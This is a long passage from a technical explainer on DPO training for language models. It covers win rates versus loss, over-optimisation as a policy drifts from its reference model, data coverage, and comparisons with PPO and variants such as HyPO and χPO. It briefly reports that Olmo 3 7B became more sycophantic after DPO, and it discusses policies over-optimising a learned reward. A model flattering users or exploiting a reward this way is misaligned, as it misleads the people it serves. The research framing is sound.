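The c-leaning policy ranks c above b, which is the wrong order. The b-leaning policy ranks them correctly but is far too confident, and the loss penalises that overconfidence more heavily than the wrong order. Labellers prefer c to b 40% of the time, and each such label adds a large loss for a policy that implies the chance is 3%. The win rate does not penalise overconfidence. Each 0.01 of probability that moves from c to b raises it by about 0.0009, regardless of how uneven the two probabilities already are.

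Both policies beat the starting model comfortably and have a lower loss than it does, so the example shows that the loss can rank two improvements in the wrong order. It does not show fresh data pushing the win rate below 0.50, as the a-and-b pairs did.

The exact numbers also depend on how one samples the pairs. If both answers come from the policy, the two losses are almost equal, at 0.524 for the c-leaning policy and 0.521 for the b-leaning one, and their order flips. But the loss then misranks other policies. A policy with probabilities of 0.55, 0.02 and 0.43 has a slightly lower loss than one with 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 (0.52 against 0.53), but it also has a lower win rate (0.66 against 0.68) and a larger KL divergence (0.90 against 0.73). These gaps are small, and in this toy setting a large fall in the loss on fresh pairs would usually mean a real improvement. Misranking is mostly a problem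 for close comparisons, such as choosing which of two late checkpoints to keep.

### What a low loss does guarantee

A lower DPO loss does count for something. Wills and colleagues identify the quantity that it controls, which they call contextual preference accuracy. For each pair, they ask whether the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, compared with the reference model, and they give half credit when the ratio hasn't changed. They then prove that

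best possible accuracy − policy's accuracy ≤ √2 × √(policy's loss − best possible loss)

For the policy trained on pairs of a and b, the loss is 0.018 above the minimum, so its accuracy can be at most 0.19 below the best possible. Its accuracy is in fact the best possible, 90% agreement with the labels, because it raised the probability of a relative to b and most labels mark a as the better answer. But it also made both answers less likely and lost more comparisons. Wills and colleagues themselves note that both answers in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves the right way, so accuracy alone doesn't establish that the generated answers are better.

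Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for the kinds of models used in practice, minimising a DPO-type loss gives no meaningful guarantee about ranking errors, which at first seems incompatible with this bound. In their proof, the data consist of a single pair of near-synonymous answers, one of which labellers always prefer. Every available model gives the two answers almost the same score, say within 0.01. A model that scores them identically then has a loss of 0.693, while the best available model has a loss of about 0.688. Despite this small difference in loss, only the best model ranks the pair correctly, because Mohri and Zhong count the tie as an error.

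The two results are consistent because they use different baselines for the loss. Wills and colleagues compare the loss with the lowest value any function could achieve, which is zero for a unanimous label. A loss of 0.693 is far from zero, so their bound allows any accuracy. Mohri and Zhong compare it with the lowest value the available models can achieve, and a loss very close to that proves little. Practitioners usually know neither baseline and see only that the loss has stopped falling.

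Mohri and Zhong's example is also a worst case, since it requires a dataset concentrated on answers that the model can barely tell apart. They study the ranking of pairs, not the win rate. To fix the problem, they propose requiring a minimum gap between the scores of the two answers, with a smaller gap for answers that mean nearly the same thing.

### Why the win rate should be the yardstick

This matters only if the win rate is the right goal. Zhang and Ranganath's uniqueness theorem supports that choice, and it follows quickly from two conditions. The condition on single answers makes the score an increasing function h of the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer. A policy with several answers is a mixture of policies that each give one, so the condition on averages determines its score too. The condition on averages also covers the opponent's answers and the prompts.

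The result is the average of h(P(y preferred to y₀ | x)) over prompts and both sets of answers. This is the win rate when h leaves the probability unchanged, and a closely related quantity otherwise. The argument does not require Bradley-Terry. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) similarly notes that one can estimate a win rate without Bradley-Terry as long as the data determine the preference probabilities for the pairs of answers being compared.

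The theorem excludes some common measures. The DPO loss on held-out pairs fails the condition on averages because it is not an average over the policy's answers. The share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability also fails this condition, because that share is the same whether the policy writes the chosen answer half the time or once in a billion attempts.

Published criticism aimed directly at the theorem is hard to find, but each of its ingredients is open to question, starting with the weighted average over answers. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives answer b has a win rate of 0.50, the same as the starting model's. But if a user draws four answers and keeps the best, the starting model produces answer a at least once in 34% of attempts and wins 63% of comparisons with a single answer from itself, while the policy that always gives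 answer b still wins 50%. One can rescue the theorem by treating "draw four and keep the best" as a policy in its own right, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation* defines a win rate for such a policy. However, that win rate is no longer a weighted average over the trained model's answers, and variety in those answers can now raise it.

The average over prompts may also rise while the policy gets worse on some of them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) divides prompts into those where the reference model is already optimal and those where it does badly. It proves that a policy that minimises DPO's loss, or any other loss in a family that includes IPO's, cannot improve on the second group without getting worse on the first.

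Other researchers look at the full distribution of win rates across prompts. In experiments from *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), methods that adjust for risk were largely indistinguishable from risk-neutral ones on a random set of prompts. On the 100 most severe unsafe prompts, however, the risk-neutral methods had very low win rates on more prompts. That difference matters when deploying a model where bad answers do serious harm, but an average over ordinary prompts would barely show it.

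The theorem also assumes a fixed opponent. The reference model is often the convenient choice, but *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that benchmarks in the style of AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, often use a strong model such as GPT-4. The choice of opponent can change which policy has the higher win rate, even when Bradley-Terry holds perfectly. This can happen, for example, between a policy that always answers b and one that answers a 17% of the time and c 83% of the time.

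| Measure | Always b | 17% a, 83% c |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Win rate against an opponent that always answers a | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Average reward | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Against a strong opponent, b hardly ever wins, so occasionally producing a is worth more than always producing b. The last row shows that the choice of h also matters, because average reward is the log-odds version of the win rate plus a constant. The theorem allows every row of this table and gives no reason to prefer one.

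Finally, the condition on single answers assumes that the preference probability captures everything relevant about a pair. That is true of the data but may not be true of the evaluator's goals. A 60% preference for b over c might mean that every labeller is nearly indifferent, or that 60% of people firmly want b and 40% firmly want c. The win rate is the same in both cases, but a developer might want to serve the second population with two different models. Zhang et al. (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that features annotators disagree about, such as response style, greatly influence evaluations of language models. Preference labels also don't record whether a confident answer was false in a way the labeller couldn't detect.

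The KL penalty is another goal of this kind. No preference pair is evidence that a policy should stay near its reference model, and under the theorem, closeness to that model plays no part in an evaluation. The usual reasons for the penalty are sensible, but they come from outside the preference data. DPO satisfies only one property in the table, and only if we accept those reasons.

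## What happens to win rates in actual DPO training runs?

In most published runs, a DPO model beats the supervised model it started from, sometimes by a wide margin. But if training moves the policy far enough from the reference model, the win rate peaks and then falls, often while the loss is still improving.

### The original comparisons with PPO

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO tested it on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. DPO earned more reward than PPO on the sentiment task. The paper evaluated the other two tasks by win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge.

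For summarisation, DPO and PPO both started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J that had been trained to summarise Reddit posts by supervised fine-tuning. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, DPO's summaries beat the human-written summaries of the test posts in about 61% of comparisons, and PPO's did in 57%. At higher temperatures, where sampling is more random, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate also exceeded that of best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the supervised model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO's inventors had barely tuned β, so these results may understate what DPO could do.

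They also asked people to compare summaries. The table below shows win rates against PPO at temperature 0.

| Judge | DPO | Supervised model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, prompt that also asks about concision | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |

All three judges agree on the order of the columns, but whether DPO or PPO comes out ahead depends on the wording of GPT-4's prompt. The main results use the prompt that asks about concision, because without it GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The 58% win rate from human judges is based on 272 responses, so its margin of error is about 6 points.

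The dialogue task used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Win rates were measured against the chosen answer for each test prompt. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat these answers, and it roughly matched best-of-128 sampling. The task was a weak test against PPO because the only PPO model was a publicly available one. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* reports no prompt or temperature at which that model beat the original Pythia-2.8B, so it treats best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO reached its best win rate quickly and then fell slightly, which the paper suggests may have been a form of over-optimisation.

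Finally, they tested the two Reddit summarisers on news articles without further training. DPO's summaries beat the ones supplied with the articles in 36% of comparisons at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, while PPO's won 26% and 23%. DPO kept its lead on unfamiliar text, although both models lost most of their comparisons.

### Later comparisons and open recipes

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison, which favoured PPO. The researchers used both methods to train the supervised version of Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on five preference datasets. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. Both methods used the same labels, but PPO also learned from new answers that the model generated during training. The scores below come from 11 benchmarks. The instruction-following category includes two versions of AlpacaEval,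 which reports win rates, and a test of whether answers obey precise instructions.

| Preference data | DPO, overall | PPO, overall | DPO, instruction following | PPO, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
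| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.4 points higher on average. DPO scored 2.5 points higher on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and training on three of them left the model worse than it was before preference training.

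A model's win rate can also be a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour. Training with DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.8 but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. PPO with one large reward model reached an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 31.6% and an overall score of 61.8, while PPO with another of the same size had a lower win rate, 26.7%, but a higher overall score, 62.8. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO training for longer, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while scores for mathematics and precise instruction following fell.

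They repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback. The overall score rose from 61.3 to 64.1 with DPO, and to 64.9 or 65.8 with PPO, depending on the size of the reward model. One sentence in the paper ranks DPO above PPO on Llama 3, but the scores show the opposite. The 2023 and 2024 comparisons used different tasks, models and PPO implementations, so it's hard to say exactly why their conclusions differ. The PPO dialogue model failed in 2023, which suggests that weak PPO baselines were part of the reason.

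Two more recent open recipes, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, begin with supervised fine-tuning, continue with DPO and finish with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that earlier open models trained with DPO, including Tülu 2 and Zephyr-Beta, did well on some benchmarks and on chat win rates but lagged in mathematics and precise instruction following, a gap the new recipe was meant to close.

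*Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO mainly to improve capabilities. Its method, delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between two answers more than on the quality of either. Good answers that were no longer useful for supervised fine-tuning became useful again when each was paired with a much worse one. In one set of 125,000 pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers and a model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. The paper credits this stage with gains that supervised fine-tuning alone couldn't provide. This differs greatly from the setting in which DPO was derived, because no labeller compares the answers and the larger model's answer is always preferred. Preferences are therefore deterministic, and the loss has no finite optimum.

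Olmo 3 7B also became more sycophantic during the DPO stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and that the reinforcement learning that followed did not undo the increase. Training on delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs judged by a GPT model.

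Some Olmo 3 models are trained without DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists six "RL-Zero" versions, which are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. They also have no supervised fine-tuning, and most specialise in one area such as mathematics or code, so comparing them with the main models can't isolate the effect of DPO.

### Does DPO teach a model to rank answers?

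*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO mostly doesn't teach the model to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones, though one might expect it to raise win rates that way. The paper measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. This is a stricter test than the DPO loss, which only rewards the chosen answer for gaining on the rejected one since training began.

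On Anthropic's dialogue data, ranking accuracy went from 46.7% before DPO to 46.1% afterwards for Tülu 2 7B, and from 46.2% to 46.5% for Zephyr 7B. Both models do worse than chance because chosen answers tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. When answers are ranked by average probability per token instead, all four figures are between 49% and 52%.

Chen and colleagues then calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation would produce. They used the formula from DPO's derivation, in which the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/β. On a dataset with four human votes per pair, the best-known open models of the time scored 40% to 42%, while the calculated ideal was usually above 90%. Part of this gap arises because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as a preference of about 99.9%, which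 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10³⁰. If the true preference behind a 4–0 vote were 85%, the factor would be about 34 million, which would correct fewer of the pairs that the reference model ranks badly.

The rest of the gap arises because training stops well short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic data, with three random seeds for each. At the checkpoint with the lowest loss on pairs held out of training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

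A short derivation shows why corrections are rare. Take a pair for which the reference model favours the rejected answer by c in log-probability, and let m be the amount by which the policy favours the chosen one:

c = log π_ref(rejected | x) − log π_ref(chosen | x)

m = log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x)

The DPO loss on this pair is

−log σ(β(m + c))

Training starts with m = −c, where the loss is log 2 = 0.69. The policy ranks the pair correctly once m reaches zero. Because the loss falls as m rises, that happens exactly when

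loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the threshold is −log σ(2) = 0.127. A loss of 0.3 on this pair would be less than half its starting value, but the policy would still prefer the wrong answer. The last column of the table gives the pair's weight in the DPO gradient when the ranking changes. The weight starts at 0.5.

| Reference model's preference for the rejected answer, c | Loss needed to correct the ranking, β = 0.1 | Gradient weight at that point |
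|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A value of 20 means that the reference model makes the rejected answer almost 500 million times as likely as the chosen one. If both answers are 200 tokens long, an average difference of only 0.1 in log-probability per token is enough to produce that value. Changing the loss function doesn't necessarily help. IPO aims for a fixed increase in m, so if c is larger than that increase, a policy with zero IPO loss always ranks the pair wrongly.

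The hardest pairs also show why a wrong ranking isn't always a problem. In one of them, a user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The chosen answer is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short answer a log-probability 458 higher, so with β = 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ to reverse the ranking. It averaged 3.05 across the three seeds, well above its starting value. Even a good model that usually gave advice would assign "You're welcome" a higher probability than any particular paragraph, because it could word the advice in countless ways. Chen and colleagues themselves don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

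In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO for one epoch (a single pass through the data) to study how fitting the preference pairs relates to writing good answers. They sampled answers to 500 prompts from each checkpoint and had a GPT-4 judge compare them with the reference model's answers. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on both the training and the test data was still falling while the win rate declined, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the decline.

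Chen and colleagues also varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying its term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. Among the best models for each setting, accuracy and win rate again moved together only when the reference model's influence was strong. They suspect that pushing the gap between the two answers too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining, but didn't test this directly. The evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and a win rate based on 500 answers has a standard error of about 2 points.

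### How far a policy can move before its win rate falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in a larger experiment. The team, which includes some of DPO's inventors, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then declined as KL divergence increased. They report similar curves for Gemma 2 2B and for Anthropic's dialogue data.

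The best value of β therefore lies somewhere in the middle. The three-answer example had no such peak because it used the true rewards.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs on this task with a weak KL constraint, most policies reached their highest win rate within the first 25% of an epoch. Their win rates then fell over the rest of the epoch as KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model at the same β and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to over-optimisation. IPO's win rate declined less than DPO's, and hardly at all on the largest model.

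RLHF has the same problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured it with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels and optimised a policy against it. The policy's true score, as judged by the gold model, can suffer when this optimisation goes too far. For reinforcement learning, they described the gain in true score by

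gain = d × (u − v log d), where d = √KL

The constants u and v depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at d = exp(u/v − 1), where the derivative is zero. It falls to zero when d is e times as large, and the KL divergence is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted this formula to DPO's win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a peak followed by a decline but don't show that this exact formula is right.

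For DPO, the win rate had little or no correlation with implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. The loss, another standard training statistic, predicted the win rate no better. For IPO, there initially seemed to be a weak relationship, but it came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures and disappeared among models of the same size.

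These experiments used small models and a narrow task, and the team said it lacked the computing power to test larger models. Recent work suggests that a small β can also harm newer models. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used DPO to train a speech generator to prefer real recordings to its own output. The word error rate, measured by running a speech recogniser on the generated speech, rose from 3.9% for the original model to 4.6% after DPO with β = 0.1 and 29.8% with β = 0.01. Two methods that score the chosen and rejected answers separately stayed below 3.8% at both settings. Word error rate is not a win rate, and the experiment covers only two values of β, but speech that a recogniser can't transcribe accurately is unlikely to win many comparisons.

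### Training signals that fade too early

The flipping condition suggests another way DPO could lose potential wins. The gradient weight depends on how the policy has moved relative to the reference model, so it can shrink while the policy still ranks a pair wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*.

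In one example, β = 1 and the reference model favours the rejected answer by 3 in log-probability. Training has reduced this gap to 1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but the pair's weight in the gradient has already dropped from 0.5 to σ(−2) = 0.12. If the loss ignored the reference model, the weight would be σ(1) = 0.73, about six times as large.

Reference models often favour the rejected answer in a preference pair. Yuan and colleagues measured three versions of Llama 3 8B as reference models on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The best had already been preference-trained with SimPO, a method that doesn't use a reference model, but it still favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs.

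Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes one term in the loss. DPO subtracts the reference model's preference for the chosen answer from the policy's preference. HyPO does the same when the reference model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and otherwise subtracts zero. Training takes essentially the same amount of compute.

Yuan and colleagues trained one copy of a supervised Llama 3 8B model with DPO and another with HyPO, using the same data and settings. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for HyPO. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the HyPO model's responses won 55.9% of the time.

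The paper's headline figure for HyPO is a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks. The version tested also uses a better reference model and requires the chosen answer to lead by an extra margin. For the Llama 3 models, the average AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 32.1% with standard DPO and 41.0% with the full method. Removing both additions lowered the full method's win rate by 4.2 points, so the change to the loss accounts for slightly more than half of the 8.9-point gain.

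It is less certain that the improvement comes from better rankings, because HyPO also pushes the policy further from the starting model on the pairs whose loss it changes. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the starting model makes b five times as likely as a. DPO's loss on pairs of a and b is lowest when a is 1.8 times as likely as b, whereas HyPO's is lowest when a is about 8 times as likely. Lowering β would also push the policy further, but on every pair. The direct comparison kept β fixed and did not match the two policies on KL divergence, so it can't show whether the gain comes from better rankings or from the larger push. In the main benchmark results, Yuan and colleagues chose between two values of β for the standard DPO baseline, which makes it less likely that a poor choice of β explains the whole gain.

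The tradeoff is that HyPO lacks DPO's theoretical guarantee, because its best solution is no longer the policy that maximises the KL-regularised reward objective. HyPO can also make labelling mistakes more harmful, because it trains hardest on pairs where the reference model's ranking contradicts the label, and that ranking is sometimes correct. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a risk when labels are very noisy.

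### Choosing a checkpoint

Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, as practitioners usually do in supervised learning, can select a DPO model trained well past its peak win rate. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs by Chen and colleagues reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch, but in the Pythia run where they tracked win rate, the win rate had begun to fall before then. On the Reddit data, win rates for policies with a weak KL constraint peaked after only a quarter of an epoch.

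Other measures based on probability have the same weakness. In the speech experiments, Vu and colleagues found that the probability of the expert recordings could rise while the generated speech became less intelligible, or fall while it improved. Assessing the quality of a checkpoint's output therefore requires generating samples and judging them.

A practical procedure is to save several checkpoints within the first epoch, sample answers from each to the same held-out prompts, and measure their win rates against the same opponent. Recording each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference model helps show whether a falling win rate is due to the model moving too far from it. If the win rate is still rising at the end of training, β may be too large or the run too short. If the earliest checkpoint has the highest win rate, a larger β or a lower learning rate is worth trying. Longer training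 can raise AlpacaEval scores while lowering mathematics scores, so it makes sense to run a few other benchmarks before choosing a checkpoint.

This approach takes more work than reading a loss curve, and small samples can mislead. With 500 comparisons per checkpoint, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If five checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the one with the highest measured win rate will, on average, score about 2.6 points above its true win rate by chance. Measuring the selected checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias.

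## What happens when the training pairs do not cover what the model writes?

As in the example with pairs of a and b, the DPO loss can stay low while the policy shifts probability to an answer that no labeller has compared. In most controlled comparisons, methods that sample new answers during training reach higher win rates than methods that use fixed pairs. Poor coverage explains only part of this advantage, and some fixed datasets work well.

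### How to measure coverage

Let μ be the distribution that produced the answers in the training pairs. It covers a policy π well if π never makes an answer much more likely than μ does:

π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C, for every prompt x and answer y

A small C means labellers have compared the kinds of answers the policy writes. In the three-answer example, if the starting model produced the pairs, a policy that always answers a has C = 1/0.1 = 10. If every pair compares a with b, no finite C exists for a policy that ever answers c.

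Global coverage requires a single C that works for every policy. One possible policy always writes the rarest answer, so C must be at least 1 divided by that answer's probability under μ. Language models give every answer some probability, so global coverage technically holds. But an answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so C must be at least about 10³⁰.

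Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference model. In the three-answer example, the optimal policy for β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.61. Among all policies within that divergence, the largest ratio is about 5.4 instead of 10.

### Why DPO needs global coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage. They assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that the reference model generated the pairs.

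Their proof that global coverage is sufficient starts with the error e(y), which is the true reward of an answer minus the learned reward. The trained policy is optimal for the learned reward. On the true KL-regularised objective, it can therefore fall short of the best policy π* by at most

average of e over answers from π* − average of e over answers from the trained policy

Training makes the error e small only on answers from the reference model. Coverage limits the effect of errors elsewhere, because if a policy writes an answer at most C times as often as the reference model does, the error on that answer counts at most C times as much. If the root-mean-square error in the reward difference between two reference answers is δ, the shortfall is at most C × δ. This bound is 0.5 when C = 10 and δ = 0.05, but it is too large to be useful when C = 10³⁰.

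A counterexample shows what can go wrong without global coverage. It has three possible answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the reference model never writes y₃.

1. The best policy π* never writes y₃ either, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities and y₃ starts at zero.
2. Suppose training produces a policy whose learned rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both too low by 0.01, which is a very small error.
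3. With β = 0.1, each of these answers then has e^(−0.01/0.1) = 0.905 times its probability under π*.
4. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the remaining 0.095 goes to y₃.
5. The reference model gives y₃ zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the objective is minus infinity.

The DPO loss does not prevent this, because the two equal errors cancel when it compares y₁ with y₂. A smaller β makes the problem worse by magnifying the error. If the learned rewards were too low by 0.1 instead of 0.01, y₃ would receive 63% of the probability.

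The penalty is infinite only if the reference model gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero, which a real language model never does. If the reference model wrote y₃ once in a million answers, and y₁ and y₂ were equally good, the policy in the example would have a KL divergence of about 1 and a penalty of only 0.1. This is a practical concern because nearly a tenth of the policy's answers would be of a kind that labellers had almost certainly never compared.

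RLHF avoids the counterexample because its KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples. Any probability on y₃ would make the penalty infinite, so the optimal policy assigns it none. More generally, if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the optimal policy's log ratio to the reference model cannot exceed 2R/β for any answer. Its KL divergence therefore cannot exceed 2R/β, and local coverage within that divergence is enough to bound the shortfall.

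This advantage depends partly on the limit on reward scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail on the same example if the reward model's scores were unlimited. They consider the limit realistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit rewards have no comparable limit. Even with the limit, the guarantee can be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 20, and an answer can be e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

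### Why a KL penalty gives weak protection

A policy can have a small KL divergence and still depend heavily on answers that the data barely cover. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.1 to an answer that the reference model writes once in a million times, and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions. Its KL divergence is

0.1 × log(100,000) + 0.9 × log(0.9) ≈ 1.06

This is less than half the divergence of a policy that always answers *a* in the three-answer example, even though the rare answer has become 100,000 times as likely, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio.

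*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. Up to constants, it is

average over answers y from π of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

For the policy above, the average is about 10,001. It matters because it limits how much reward errors can grow when the policy moves away from the reference model:

average error on the policy's answers ≤ √(average ratio) × root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers

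The square root of 10,001 is about 100, so a reward model with a typical error of 0.05 on reference answers could be off by an average of 5 on this policy's answers. A chi-squared penalty on such a policy would be very large, but a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would be only 0.11.

Huang and colleagues turn the new penalty into an algorithm called χPO by changing essentially one line of DPO. They replace log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability of an answer to the reference model's. They keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra that removes the reward model. They also clip the difference between the two answers' scores.

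Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1. The optimal policy under the KL penalty can make an answer up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the reference model does. Under the χPO penalty, the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor. This tighter limit lowers the win rate when the rewards are accurate. In the three-answer example with β = 1, χPO's optimal policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30. It wins 56% of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO's optimal policy wins 69%.

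χPO has a stronger guarantee than DPO. To come within ε of a target policy's average reward, χPO needs a number of labels roughly proportional to that policy's average ratio divided by ε². The number for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the network can express, even when the target itself is well covered. The proof for χPO assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β also depends on quantities the user doesn't know. Huang and colleagues show that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

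Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss provides the guarantee only if the set of available policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise changes in the model's internal representations instead of its token probabilities, and report consistent improvements on AlpacaEval 2. However, they compute these representations on the answers in the preference dataset, so the penalty doesn't directly cover what the policy writes.

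### PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler version of the counterexample with y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference model again never writes y₃, and the only training pair marks y₁ as chosen over y₂. A policy that assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 has a DPO loss of zero, even though it usually writes y₃.

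Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO tends to favour answers outside the data, but their example shows only that the loss allows this. The example also assumes that the label always favours y₁, an assumption that Song and colleagues later removed. A small experiment with eight prompts, eight possible answers and small neural networks provides better evidence. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model used for PPO also gave some uncompared answers high scores, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

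They then compared the methods on real tasks, including an iterative version of DPO. In each round, the current model generates new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The latest model becomes the reference for the next round. The dialogue results below use Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the programming results use Code Llama 34B.

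| Method | Dialogue reward | Dialogue wins against the supervised model | APPS, introductory problems solved | CodeContests problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | – | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53% | – | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The dialogue rewards came from a separate reward model not used in training, and GPT-4 judged the wins. PPO won 42% and lost 30% of comparisons against DPO, and won 36% and lost 28% against iterative DPO; the rest were ties. If a tie counts as half a win, PPO's win rate was 56% against DPO and 54% against iterative DPO. On dialogue, fresh samples clearly raised the reward but hardly changed the win rate.

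The programming results differ much more. APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems with tests for checking solutions. A model had five attempts at each APPS problem, while for each CodeContests problem it generated 1,000 programs and submitted ten that passed the public tests. After one epoch of ordinary DPO on CodeContests, the model solved none of the problems and often wrote meaningless code. Iterative DPO also did worse than the supervised model on both collections.

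Coverage alone can't easily explain these failures. On APPS, iterative DPO used programs that the base model had generated, and the tests labelled them almost perfectly. When all five of the model's attempts failed, it used solutions from the dataset instead, so some chosen answers were unlike the model's own. But a fall to zero looks more like a breakdown in training than a gradual drift towards answers that the training pairs don't cover.

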